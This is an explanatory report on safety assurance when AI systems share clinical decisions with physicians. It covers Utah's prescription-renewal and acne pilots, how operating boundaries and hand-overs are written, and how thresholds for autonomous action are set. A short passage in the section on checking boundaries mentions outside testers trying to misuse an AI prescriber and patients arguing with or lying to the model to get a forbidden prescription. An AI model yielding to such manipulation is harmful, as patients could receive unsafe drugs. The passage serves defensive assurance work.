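# Safety assurance for clinical systems shared by human and AI physicians

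## What it means for human and AI physicians to share clinical decisions

A clinical decision is a choice about one patient's care, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a hospital discharge. Software has informed these choices for decades, but with few exceptions a licensed human has made them. In the mid-2020s, some clinics, health systems and US states began letting AI systems make certain decisions, with human physicians checking the results or taking the cases the AI cannot handle. Safety assurance means showing, before and during use, that such an arrangement is safe enough for its patients. Much of its method comes from industries such as nuclear power and rail, whose operators have long had to argue in writing that a plant or a signalling system is fit to run.

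### A repeat prescription, step by step

Suppose a patient in Utah with high blood pressure has an expired prescription. Renewing it generally requires a licensed prescriber, and pharmacists typically cannot do it themselves (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026). Instead of booking an appointment, the patient goes to Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions under an agreement with the state. The process below comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

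The patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name on the label to the patient and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a network of prescription histories, for anything more recent. If the history shows a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise, the AI takes a medical history: what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, new illnesses, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests needed for the drug. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

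An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as the work of an AI. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it is sent. The pharmacist can refer any renewal back to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a human at any point. Each of these transfers from the AI to a human clinician is a hand-over.

Several parties therefore share the decision. An earlier clinician chose the drug and the dose, and the AI can change neither. The company and the state chose which drugs qualify and excluded controlled substances (drugs under tighter legal restriction, such as opioids). The AI judges whether the patient should continue the drug for another 30, 60 or 90 days. Tanner reported that in early November 2026 a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request before any approval took effect.

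### Advice and authority

In this report, an AI physician is an AI system with authority to make or issue a clinical decision for an individual patient. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) uses the term for four pilots in Utah. The term does not imply a legal licence. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US physicians, has a policy against licensing AI as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*).

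One way to tell advice from authority is to ask what happens if no human does anything. Advice changes a patient's care only if someone acts on it, while a decision made with authority takes effect unless someone steps in. The AMA uses the same test in its taxonomy for coding medical services. At the lowest of its three levels of "autonomous" AI, a physician must act before anything happens; at the highest, the AI starts treatment and the physician must act to contest it. A later AMA revision, *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, sharpened the definitions but kept the core structure. A reader who sees "autonomous" in a product description should therefore check which level it means.

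A system can go from advising physicians to making decisions itself without any change to its code. If Doctronic's physicians stop signing renewals in advance, the same model's mistakes will reach the pharmacy.

### Four ways to divide the work

**The AI advises and a human decides.** Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, examined a prototype that researchers at Imperial College London built for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. It reads 48 features from the patient's electronic record and recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for each four-hour window. The clinician chooses whether to follow the recommendation. Habli and colleagues see a dilemma in this seemingly cautious arrangement. Clinicians get little from the AI if they work out their own view each time, but they effectively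 give up control if they accept its advice blindly. The interviews in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) suggest that most clinical AI marketed as "agentic" is still of this kind, providing tightly bounded assistance.

**The AI decides, with review before release.** A clinician checks the AI's decision before it takes effect, as in Doctronic's first phase. As when the AI only advises, nothing happens without a human, but here the clinician starts from a finished answer that only needs approval rather than an open question. This makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it.

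**The AI decides, with review after release.** The AI's decision takes effect first, and a clinician later reviews every case or a sample. Doctronic's plan moves to this arrangement after the first 250 patients. Physicians review every decision for the next 1,000, then 5–10% of renewals each month. Safety now depends on finding errors while there is still time to correct them. A reviewer may have days to recall a blood-pressure tablet, but there may be no time to correct a decision to send home a patient with chest pain. Sampling also leaves some decisions unreviewed. If ten dangerous renewals go out in a month, a random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 65%.

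**The AI decides alone within a zone and hands over the rest.** *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) describes a version from radiology called decision referral. The AI settles the cases it can decide with high certainty, nobody rechecks them, and clinicians handle everything else. *Finding a Safe, Efficacious, and Ethical Path Through the Development Process* (Abramoff, Tobey and Char) gives the example of an AI that diagnoses diabetic eye disease at the point of care with no physician reading the result. Human reviewers no longer duplicate the AI's work, but this may save less effort than the case count suggests, because the AI probably takes the easiest cases. Safety also depends on the AI handing over the right cases, because no clinician will see the ones it wrongly keeps.

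One system can combine these arrangements, as Doctronic's last phase would with a zone, hand-overs and a monthly sample. The arrangements also need not be stages toward more automation. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, sort hospital AI in a similar way and state that more automation is not a goal in itself. They think human review of each output may be the right permanent arrangement for many uses. They add a "silent" mode, in which the AI runs in the background and staff log its outputs without acting on them. Hospitals can use this mode to test a system before anyone shares decisions with it.

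Other authors prefer numbered levels, on the model of self-driving cars. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, runs from level 0, where software is a passive instrument, to level 5, where it perceives, decides and acts without real-time supervision inside a tightly limited setting. The break comes at level 3, the first at which the AI acts on the patient's care instead of informing someone who does. The match with the four arrangements is only approximate:

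| Arrangement | What puts the decision into effect | When a clinician sees the case | Term in Poursoltan and colleagues | Level in Shujaat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, human decides | The clinician's own decision | Throughout | Human-in-the-loop | 1–2 |
| Review before release | The clinician's approval | Before it takes effect | Human-in-the-loop | 2 |
| Review after release | The AI's decision | Afterwards, all cases or a sample | Human-on-the-loop | 3–4 |
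| AI alone within a zone | The AI's decision, inside the zone | Only after a hand-over | Automated | 4–5 |

Levels are useful shorthand but can mislead. Shujaat's scheme is conceptual, and nobody has validated it empirically. Its most useful feature is probably that it rates each task separately, since one product may read an image at level 4 and plan treatment at level 2. The top level also differs between scales. In Shujaat's scheme, level 5 still has narrow limits, whereas in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) it means that the AI does everything without human involvement. A level number alone doesn't show which patients, drugs or settings it covers, and that is most of what one needs to know to judge safety.

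### Why safety belongs to the joint system

A hazard is a situation that can lead to patient harm. In the Utah example, one hazard is an active renewal for a drug that the patient should have stopped. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so a rare fatal error and a common trivial one can both deserve attention. A safety case is the document that results from assurance. It gives a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, it might open by claiming that renewing certain drugs for certain patients through a given process is acceptably safe, and then give the reasons. Saying that the model is accurate is not enough. A large part of the purpose of writing the reasons down is to let other people challenge them.

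The system in that argument has to be the joint system, meaning the human clinicians, AI, software, records and procedures that together produce a decision. Suppose our patient's potassium has risen to a dangerous level, but the blood test showing it is in a hospital record that Doctronic's AI cannot open. When asked about tests, the patient truthfully answers that they are up to date. The AI follows the guidelines based on the patient's answers, and the reviewing physician sees the same answers and agrees. The pharmacist sees a familiar drug at a familiar dose. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the patient is still in danger. The doctor who first prescribed the drug might have caught the problem, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that this doctor may not know about the renewal, because the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although it does send the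 data to Surescripts.

The case is invented, but Utah officials have worried about the same gap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) discussed whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. The State of Utah later listed its improvements to the pilot after early data. They included stronger requirements on records and continuity of care, outside validation of the reported data and the removal of one drug, but no change to the AI model.

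For the same reason, an AI tool can score well on tests and still give poor results in practice. Habli and colleagues cite ambulance call handlers, who miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. AI tools that detect these arrests may do well on past recordings, but they have not demonstrably improved overall performance of the task in real settings. In hospitals, existing non-AI systems already identify many patients who are getting worse, but staff do not always step up treatment in response. A more accurate alarm does not help if the team still fails to respond.

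Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results are encouraging about the model, but they measure agreement with clinicians, not whether patients were harmed, and they come from urgent-care visits, which differ from prescription renewals. They also do not show whether a pharmacist's query reaches a physician in time.

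The joint-system view does not have to favour human supervision, because human reviewers are part of the system and can make it worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss correct AI diagnoses in favour of their own first impressions. The joint-system view requires evidence about the combination, whether or not it supports human supervision, and that evidence is thin. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported positive findings. But 88 of the 140 concerned diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans, and most measured short-term performance on the task. Researchers often discussed patient safety but rarely tested it.

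### Bounded design and improvised deployment

If safety depends on the whole arrangement, somebody has to write it down. The operating boundary is the written statement of which patients, tasks, inputs, settings and actions the AI has authority over, and which it does not. A bounded design is a joint system whose operators fix this boundary before use, enforce it during use, and change it only by a recorded decision based on evidence. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues for much the same design under the name "bounded intelligence", and suggests that developers ask what evidence would justify the next level of action instead of whether a system is intelligent enough.

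In another Utah pilot, at the psychiatry clinic Legion Health, the AI supports refills for stable patients on existing, non-controlled medicines, such as common treatments for anxiety and depression. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it does not diagnose, start new drugs or adjust doses. Beyond this description, a bounded design needs a definition of "stable" that software can check and limits that hold when a patient or a busy clinician pushes against them.

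Improvised deployment is AI use that begins without a written boundary, or expands beyond one, with no new safety assessment. For example, a hospital might buy a tool to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. On a short-staffed night, doctors begin to treat unflagged X-rays as normal and send patients home on that basis. After a few months, this is routine, and the department is using the tool for diagnosis, which nobody tested it for. Habli and colleagues call this scope creep and attribute it partly to people overestimating what the AI can do.

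A deployment can grow without being improvised. Legion's refills followed Doctronic's but had their own approval. Still, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that allowing one use of AI tends to let in far more of it than anyone first envisaged. A series of approvals can also drift if each relies on the previous one and nobody re-examines the evidence.

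### Why the question became practical

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay published in JAMA in August 2026, claims that AI now rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks, including taking a history, listing possible diagnoses and managing chronic disease. It predicts that AI alone will overtake physicians working with AI. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop. The two sides disagree less about how well models reason than about whether reasoning ability should determine who decides, and results on isolated tasks do little to resolve that question.

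Clinicians are also scarce. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of their area, and some have no providers at all. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the trial would show where AI could lower costs and widen access in low-risk care. The shortage also affects the safety argument, because patients who can't renew a prescription through AI may have a gap in treatment, which carries its own risks.

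In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the pilot as the first state-approved US programme to let an AI take part legally in renewal decisions. Existing law did not allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). By October the state had also agreed to let an AI examine patients and write new prescriptions without direct human oversight, for one year and only for mild-to-moderate acne, TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reported. A model bill that would license companies to provide care through AI failed in Idaho and Iowa. Its sponsors have since published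 a new version, which Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes.

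## Writing down what the AI may decide and what it must hand over

The rule "The AI may renew repeat prescriptions for stable patients" is too vague for a programmer to implement or an inspector to check. It doesn't specify which drugs the AI may renew, which patients count as stable or how the software would determine this. An operating boundary settles these points in writing before clinical use begins.

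### The parts of a boundary

The ten parts below cover most of what a boundary needs. It helps to write them in order, because later parts depend on earlier ones. For example, the required inputs depend on the choice of drugs and patients. The right-hand column gives an invented example of a service that renews prescriptions for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet.

| Part | What to write down | Example |
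|---|---|---|
| Task | The decision the AI makes | Whether to continue lisinopril at the current dose |
| Patients | Who qualifies, in terms that staff or software can check | Adults who have taken this dose for at least six months |
| Required inputs | Each fact the AI needs, its source and how old it may be | Pharmacy history, a recent blood-pressure reading, kidney and potassium tests, the patient's answers |
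| Setting | Where and through what channel | Patients who are in the state and use the clinic's app |
| Permitted actions | Everything the AI may do | Approve one 90-day supply, or hand over |
| Exclusions | Cases the AI never takes | Pregnancy, severe kidney disease, a past allergic reaction to the drug |
| Hand-over triggers | Events that stop a case under way | Fainting, a dose that doesn't match, a missing test, a request for a human |
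| Safe fallback | What happens if the AI stops and no human answers | A short supply from the pharmacist and a call the next day |
| Named human roles | Who takes the hand-over and how fast, and who owns the boundary | The duty physician, the same day; the medical director |
| Expiry date | When the authority ends unless someone renews it | Twelve months after signing |

An exclusion keeps a case out from the start, and a trigger stops a case that has already begun. The two overlap. Pregnancy, for example, should probably be both, since some patients will mention it only when the AI asks about new symptoms.

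The AI has to be limited to the actions on a list of permitted actions. A list of forbidden actions is not enough, because its author would have to think of every mistake in advance. The fallback for a failed hand-over is easy to forget because it matters only when the AI has stopped and the duty physician cannot take over, for example because the physician is ill or the network is down.

In Utah, the applicant writes the first draft. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, this is a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more on the product's clinical scope, technology and risks. Outside experts review it, the company may have to revise it, and a public version becomes Schedule B of the contract. Schedule A lists the rules the state will relax. Doctronic's Schedule B is ten pages long. The Office generally accepts a concrete commitment to build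 a safeguard later, so readers of any Schedule B should check which of its limits already exist in the software. On an earlier form, the Office's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, applicants name the vulnerable groups who could use the product, such as minors, pregnant patients and people who don't speak English.

### What carries over from self-driving cars

Engineers of self-driving cars met a version of this problem earlier. They use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system may operate. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, and covers limits such as weather, place, time of day and type of road. A car might drive itself only on mapped motorways, in daylight, below a set speed. If conditions no longer meet these limits, either a human takes over or the car brings itself to a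 "minimal risk condition", typically by stopping.

Medicine can borrow the central idea of claiming safety only for stated conditions. But a car can sense when it reaches many of its limits, since its cameras detect rain and satellite positioning shows whether the road is on the map. Clinical software often can't do this. Drug Topics (2026) published the example of a patient renewing lisinopril, whose blood pressure the pharmacist can measure but Doctronic's AI cannot. Lisinopril can also seriously harm a fetus, and pregnancy is even harder to check because a patient who truthfully answers "no" may be pregnant without knowing it.

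A medical boundary therefore has to replace many facts about the patient with things software can observe. "Not pregnant" becomes "answered no when asked today" or, for a more dangerous drug, "has a negative test from the past week". The gap between the fact and its stand-in creates hazards, and the boundary's author should document it.

Missing information needs its own rule. If the AI finds no potassium result, nobody may have ordered the test, or another hospital may have done it and found a dangerous level. Software that treats "no abnormal result found" as "normal" will approve the drug in both cases. The cautious rule is to treat a case with missing information as outside the AI's boundary and hand it over. This produces more hand-overs, which may not be worthwhile for a drug where the missing fact rarely matters, so somebody has to choose the rule for each drug.

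An automated car checks its surroundings continuously, but a prescription renewal remains in effect for up to 90 days after the AI last checked the patient. A patient who is inside the boundary on Monday may start an interacting drug on Thursday. The boundary should therefore specify the length of each supply and the date of the next review.

Finally, medicine often has no safe default comparable to pulling over in a car. A patient who suddenly stops apixaban, which prevents blood clots, has a higher risk of stroke, so refusing to renew a prescription can cause harm even if it looks cautious. Utah already has a possible fallback. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited a state rule that lets a pharmacist supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. Doctronic's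 contract does not mention this option.

### Doctronic's limits, as the contract sets them

In October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division signed a contract with Doctronic that is strongest in defining the AI's task and permitted actions. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change the treatment. These limits are easy to test by comparing the new prescription with the old one. The company cannot use the state's permission for anything else on its website, and any change to the proposal needs written approval.

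The required inputs are fairly clear too. Besides the label photograph and the Surescripts query, the contract requires an identity check that meets a federal standard, partly to stop people opening several accounts to collect several refills. In the eight-part assessment that follows, the AI takes the patient's medical history, confirms the drug's name, dose, frequency and route, and asks about symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

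Much of this depends on what the patient reports. For laboratory tests, the contract requires the AI to establish "completion of appropriate surveillance laboratory tests", which means checking that the patient had the tests but not what they found. The patient with the unseen potassium result would meet that requirement.

The contract is much vaguer about who qualifies. It limits the service to Utah residents but does not exclude pregnant patients or set a minimum age, though the identity check may turn away minors in practice. Most of the other limits come from the formulary, the list of eligible drugs. It has 192 entries, from melatonin and vitamin D to apixaban, and almost all of them give only the drug's name, class and one or two uses, with no strength or form.

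That causes some odd results. Ketorolac, a strong painkiller, is on the list, although its US label limits treatment with the tablets to five days and the shortest renewal is 30 days. The rules therefore allow a 30-day renewal of the tablets, though a physician or pharmacist would probably catch it. The list gives contraception as a use of medroxyprogesterone, which is injected for that purpose, but the Office's memorandum describes injectables as excluded. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a reply to the state medical board, describes renewals for "specific chronic conditions", but the list includes a cough-and-cold mixture.

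Pharmacists and patients can send a case to a physician, and the AI must do so automatically when there is conflicting information, signs of a possible complication from the drug, or clinical complexity that "exceeds predetermined safety thresholds". The contract does not state these thresholds, a deadline for the physician's response, or how many refills make up the "limited number" allowed before a visit to a clinician. Doctronic may have all of these figures in its software, but an outside tester working from the contract could not tell a correct hand-over from a missed one.

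The weakest part of the contract is the fallback. If the software can't read the label or match the name, the AI apologises and gives the patient an email address for technical support. It does this even when the problem is clinical, as it is for a patient with a torn label and two tablets left. The patient can still ask for a physician, but the AI doesn't hand over automatically.

The contract also exempts the AI from Utah's requirement that telehealth providers create medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic must log every decision point, which helps auditors, but a log kept inside the company is of little use to the patient's next doctor.

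### The dispute over health records

In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's medical record, which Doctronic's AI does not have. The Office first noted that the record would add recent test results, blood pressure over time, diagnoses a patient might not volunteer, past drug reactions and notes from other clinicians. If a hospital told a patient last week to stop a drug, the prescription may still look active in the pharmacy data.

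The Office set out three options:

- **Option A** would make the record a condition. Doctronic could issue an AI renewal only if it retrieved the record through a recognised exchange network, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician, after which the company would keep a record of its own.
- **Option B** would make it a recommendation. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would have to suggest the same two routes. A patient could refuse both and still get the renewal, and Doctronic would log the reason.
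- **Option C** would leave the contract as it was.

The Office recommended Option B partly because of access. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and these patients may gain most from the service but have no record to retrieve. However, Option A would have excluded fewer of them than this figure suggests, because a free appointment would also have met its requirement. Only patients who had no record and refused the appointment would have been excluded.

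Another reason was that many human prescribers also work without the full record. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and pharmacists issue emergency refills from dispensing history alone. This is a fair argument against holding AI to a standard that people don't meet, but the Office conceded that the comparison is incomplete. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, pharmacists may know them, and past results matter most in chronic disease. An emergency refill also only covers the gap until the prescriber is available, while a series of 90-day renewals can take the prescriber's place.

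The Office also expected Option B to produce useful data on why patients decline. But its main safety argument was that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, so requiring records for the other drugs would add little protection.

The Office was partly right to say that the contract explicitly excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list omits warfarin, lithium, methotrexate and digoxin, which all need blood tests, but the contract contains no rule excluding such drugs. The only type of drug it excludes by name is controlled substances. The state could therefore add lithium later without breaking any written principle.

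The Office's own examples also count against the argument. To show why records matter, it cited kidney tests for patients on metformin (a diabetes drug), liver tests for patients on statins, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an SSRI (a common type of antidepressant). Doctronic's list includes metformin, five statins and five SSRIs. Later in the memorandum, the Office proposed requiring laboratory results for several drugs that were still on the list.

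The formulary reduces the need for records but doesn't remove it, and how much remains depends on the drug. A missing record matters little for loratadine, an allergy tablet, but a lot for apixaban. Any single rule for all 192 drugs will therefore be too strict for some or too loose for others.

### Repairs for particular drugs

The memorandum's last section takes this route. Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns about certain drugs, and after consulting clinical experts the Office proposed the following:

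- Remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones, along with other drugs of its class.
- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots, ask before every refill about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" goes to a physician. The first supply lasts 30 days, a physician sees the patient at about day 90 and then reviews the case twice a year, and current laboratory results must be on file before release.
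- For steroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone, never let the AI renew a short tapering course by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone see a physician at day 60 and then every three months, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed salt and water), require a basic blood chemistry panel "on file within 30 days of the first refill" and a physician visit at day 90.

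These limits are far better than "clinical complexity" because a tester can check them, for example by inventing a patient on apixaban who reports unusual bruising and seeing whether the renewal goes out. The laboratory requirement also amounts to Option A for a few drugs, since a patient who refuses both the record and the appointment would need another way to supply the results.

The proposals still have gaps. They name chlorthalidone but not hydrochlorothiazide, a closely related diuretic on the same list, and clopidogrel but not ticagrelor, which also raises the risk of bleeding. The 30-day rule for chlorthalidone is ambiguous because the blood test could come before or after the refill. If the test comes after, the AI would approve the first supply without knowing the result.

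According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has removed flecainide and a headache drug containing butalbital from the formulary. Butalbital is a barbiturate and can cause dependence, so it never fit the scope statement in the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which excludes "controlled or addictive substances". The status of the other changes is less clear. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists improved requirements on health records and a clarified process for certain drugs, but the Office's published answer on changes to the contract mentions neither. A patient or pharmacist therefore can't tell from these documents whether Doctronic must have a blood test on file before its AI renews apixaban.

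### Two narrower boundaries

Legion Health, the psychiatry clinic, has a much shorter list. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) names 13 drugs, mostly antidepressants. The contract excludes antipsychotics, lithium and several other groups, as well as any drug that needs new lab tests or a heart tracing before it can be renewed safely. The Office's memorandum wrongly attributed this rule to Doctronic's contract.

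Legion's contract also makes the word "stable" somewhat more precise. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that patients must have an existing treatment plan with a psychiatrist and no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. A hospital stay is easier to verify than stability, which is a judgement, because the stay has a date that someone can check. But unless Legion can see hospital records, it relies on patients to report their stays.

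The AI must hand over to a clinician when there are signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, mania, pregnancy, severe side effects, worsening symptoms, or a mismatch in identity or prescription. A summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the hand-over as immediate, but TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, which would be three eight-hour working days. The two accounts could both be correct if the AI stops at once and the clinician reviews the case later, but then a suicidal patient needs a fallback while waiting, such as a transfer to a crisis line.

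Eleven of the 13 drugs are also on Doctronic's list. Doctronic's contract has only general triggers for handing a patient to a clinician, and none that names suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. If Legion's AI hands over a patient because of possible mania, the patient could ask Doctronic for the same antidepressant an hour later. Doctronic's AI might well catch the problem, but its contract has no specific rule for a tester to check it against.

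Nolla Health's AI covers the narrowest range of conditions but has more authority, because it diagnoses acne and starts treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's statement that the system can't write open-ended prescriptions. It uses facial photographs and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatment pathways, which contain only skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the exclusions: patients under 18, severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding, and known contraindications or organ impairment.

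A menu makes testing easier because reviewers can examine every treatment the AI could issue. Acne also suits the kind of boundary used for self-driving cars better than blood pressure does, because a camera can capture much of what matters. But a photograph can't show pregnancy or liver disease, so some of Nolla's hard stops probably depend on what the patient reports.

| Part | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
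|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Renew existing psychiatric prescriptions | Diagnose and treat mild-to-moderate acne |
| Patients | Utah residents | Stable Utah residents who are in the state, with no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year | Adults in Utah |
| Drugs | 192 at signing | 13 named, mostly antidepressants | Approved skin treatments |
| Main exclusions | Controlled substances, new drugs, changes to treatment | The same, plus antipsychotics, lithium and drugs that need new tests | Oral drugs, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding |
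| Triggers | General | Specific psychiatric and safety signs | Fixed hard stops |
| Term | 12 months from October 2025, extendable | 12 months from March 2026 | Until 5 October 2027 |

Every exclusion from the AI's scope sends somebody back to the waiting list, and a service that covers only 13 drugs cannot help a rural patient who has run out of insulin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy uses a sensible rule for this trade-off. It is less willing to test a use the more severe and harder to undo the harm from a wrong answer would be.

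### Checking a boundary

A boundary is testable if two people reading it independently would agree on whether a given case falls inside. It is enforceable if something stops the AI when a case falls outside. An instruction to a language model is a weak barrier, because a determined patient can argue with the model or lie to it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, outside testers who tried to misuse Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities. The Office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users and noted hard stops against controlled drugs. A stronger design puts the limit in separate software that checks the drug against the list before a prescription reaches the pharmacy, regardless of the model's output. The Office now expects future proposals for new prescriptions to include fixed rules of this kind.

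These questions will expose most weak boundaries:

1. Can you write ten test patients, five just inside the boundary and five just outside, and get two clinicians to sort them the same way using only the document?
2. For each limit, does the document show whether the AI measures the fact, reads it in a record or takes the patient's word?
3. What does the AI do when a required fact is missing, out of date or contradicted by another source?
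4. Does the drug list give strengths, forms and maximum durations, and does every entry fit the exclusions written elsewhere?
5. Do words such as "stable", "complex" and "regular" have definitions that software can apply?
6. Does each hand-over trigger name the person who receives the case and a deadline in clock hours?
7. If that person doesn't respond, what happens to a patient who will run out of tablets tomorrow?
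8. Which limits sit in fixed code, which depend on the model following instructions, and which are still only promises?
9. Has someone outside the company tried to get a forbidden prescription, and did the attempt fail?
10. Can the pharmacist and the patient read the current version, including every amendment?
11. Who can change the boundary, what evidence do they need, and on what date does the AI's authority end if nobody acts?

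## Setting the thresholds for acting alone and for asking a human

Software can check some limits in an operating boundary, such as whether a drug is on the list, but others are matters of degree. For example, Doctronic's contract requires a hand-over when a case is too complex, without giving a number for "too complex". To set such a threshold, somebody has to decide how often the AI may be wrong when it acts alone, then find out which cases meet that standard.

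### From one score to three zones

Many diagnostic AIs give each patient a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for patients more likely to have the disease. A single cut-off forces the AI to call every patient positive or negative, even when the score is close to the cut-off. With two cut-offs, the AI acts as if the disease is present when the score is above the upper one, for example by booking a biopsy, and rules the disease out when the score is below the lower one. It refers patients with scores in between to a human.

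Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people for a cancer that 1% of them have. The AI clears 6,000 people, who get no further check, and the programme requires these all-clears to be 99.9% reliable. At most 6 of the 6,000 may therefore have cancer. If exactly 6 do, the standard measures of a test come out as follows, counting everyone the AI did not clear as positive:

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
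|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease who test positive | 94 of 100, or 94% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the disease who test negative | 5,994 of 9,900, or 61% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of negative results that are correct | 5,994 of 6,000, or 99.9% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of positive results that are correct | 94 of 4,000, or 2.4% |

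The decision to let the AI act on a result should be based on the predictive values, which give the probability that a positive or negative result is correct. Sensitivity and specificity are measured among people already known to be ill or healthy, and nobody knows which a patient is when the result arrives. Here the AI can clear people alone, but it can't book biopsies alone for the other 4,000. It would need a much higher upper cut-off to book biopsies without asking a human.

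A required NPV means little without the prevalence, which is the share of the population with the disease. In this programme, an AI that cleared all 10,000 people would find no cancers but still have an NPV of 99%, so it would meet a strict-sounding requirement of 99%.

The NPV is also an average over everyone in the zone. If five of the six missed cancers are among the 1,000 cleared people with the highest scores, the risk in that group is 1 in 200, half the risk of an unscreened person. The people just below the cut-off are therefore worth checking separately.

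### The Safety-Aware ROC method

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, turned the three zones into a procedure. Its name comes from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a test's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. Developers usually summarise the curve by the area under it, or AUC. This is the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the AUC covers all cut-offs, including many that no clinic would use. The Safety-Aware version looks for the cut-offs that meet a stated requirement:

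1. Clinicians choose two reliability levels, a minimum PPV for ruling disease in and a minimum NPV for ruling it out.
2. The hospital collects past cases that have both an AI score and a confirmed diagnosis.
3. Software tries every score in the data as a cut-off. The rule-out safe zone ends at the highest cut-off for which the patients below it still meet the required NPV.
4. The rule-in safe zone starts at the lowest cut-off for which the patients at or above it meet the required PPV.
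5. The scores in between form the gray zone, and a human reviews those cases.
6. The hospital works out the cost of the gray zone, both as a share of all patients and as the "Gray Zone Area".

The Gray Zone Area is a product of two shares:

Gray Zone Area = (share of healthy patients the AI does not rule out) × (share of ill patients the AI does not rule in)

A smaller area is better, but the area is a poor guide to staffing. If the AI fails to rule out 30% of healthy patients and fails to rule in 40% of ill ones, the area is only 0.12. At 1% prevalence, clinicians would still have to read about 30% of all cases.

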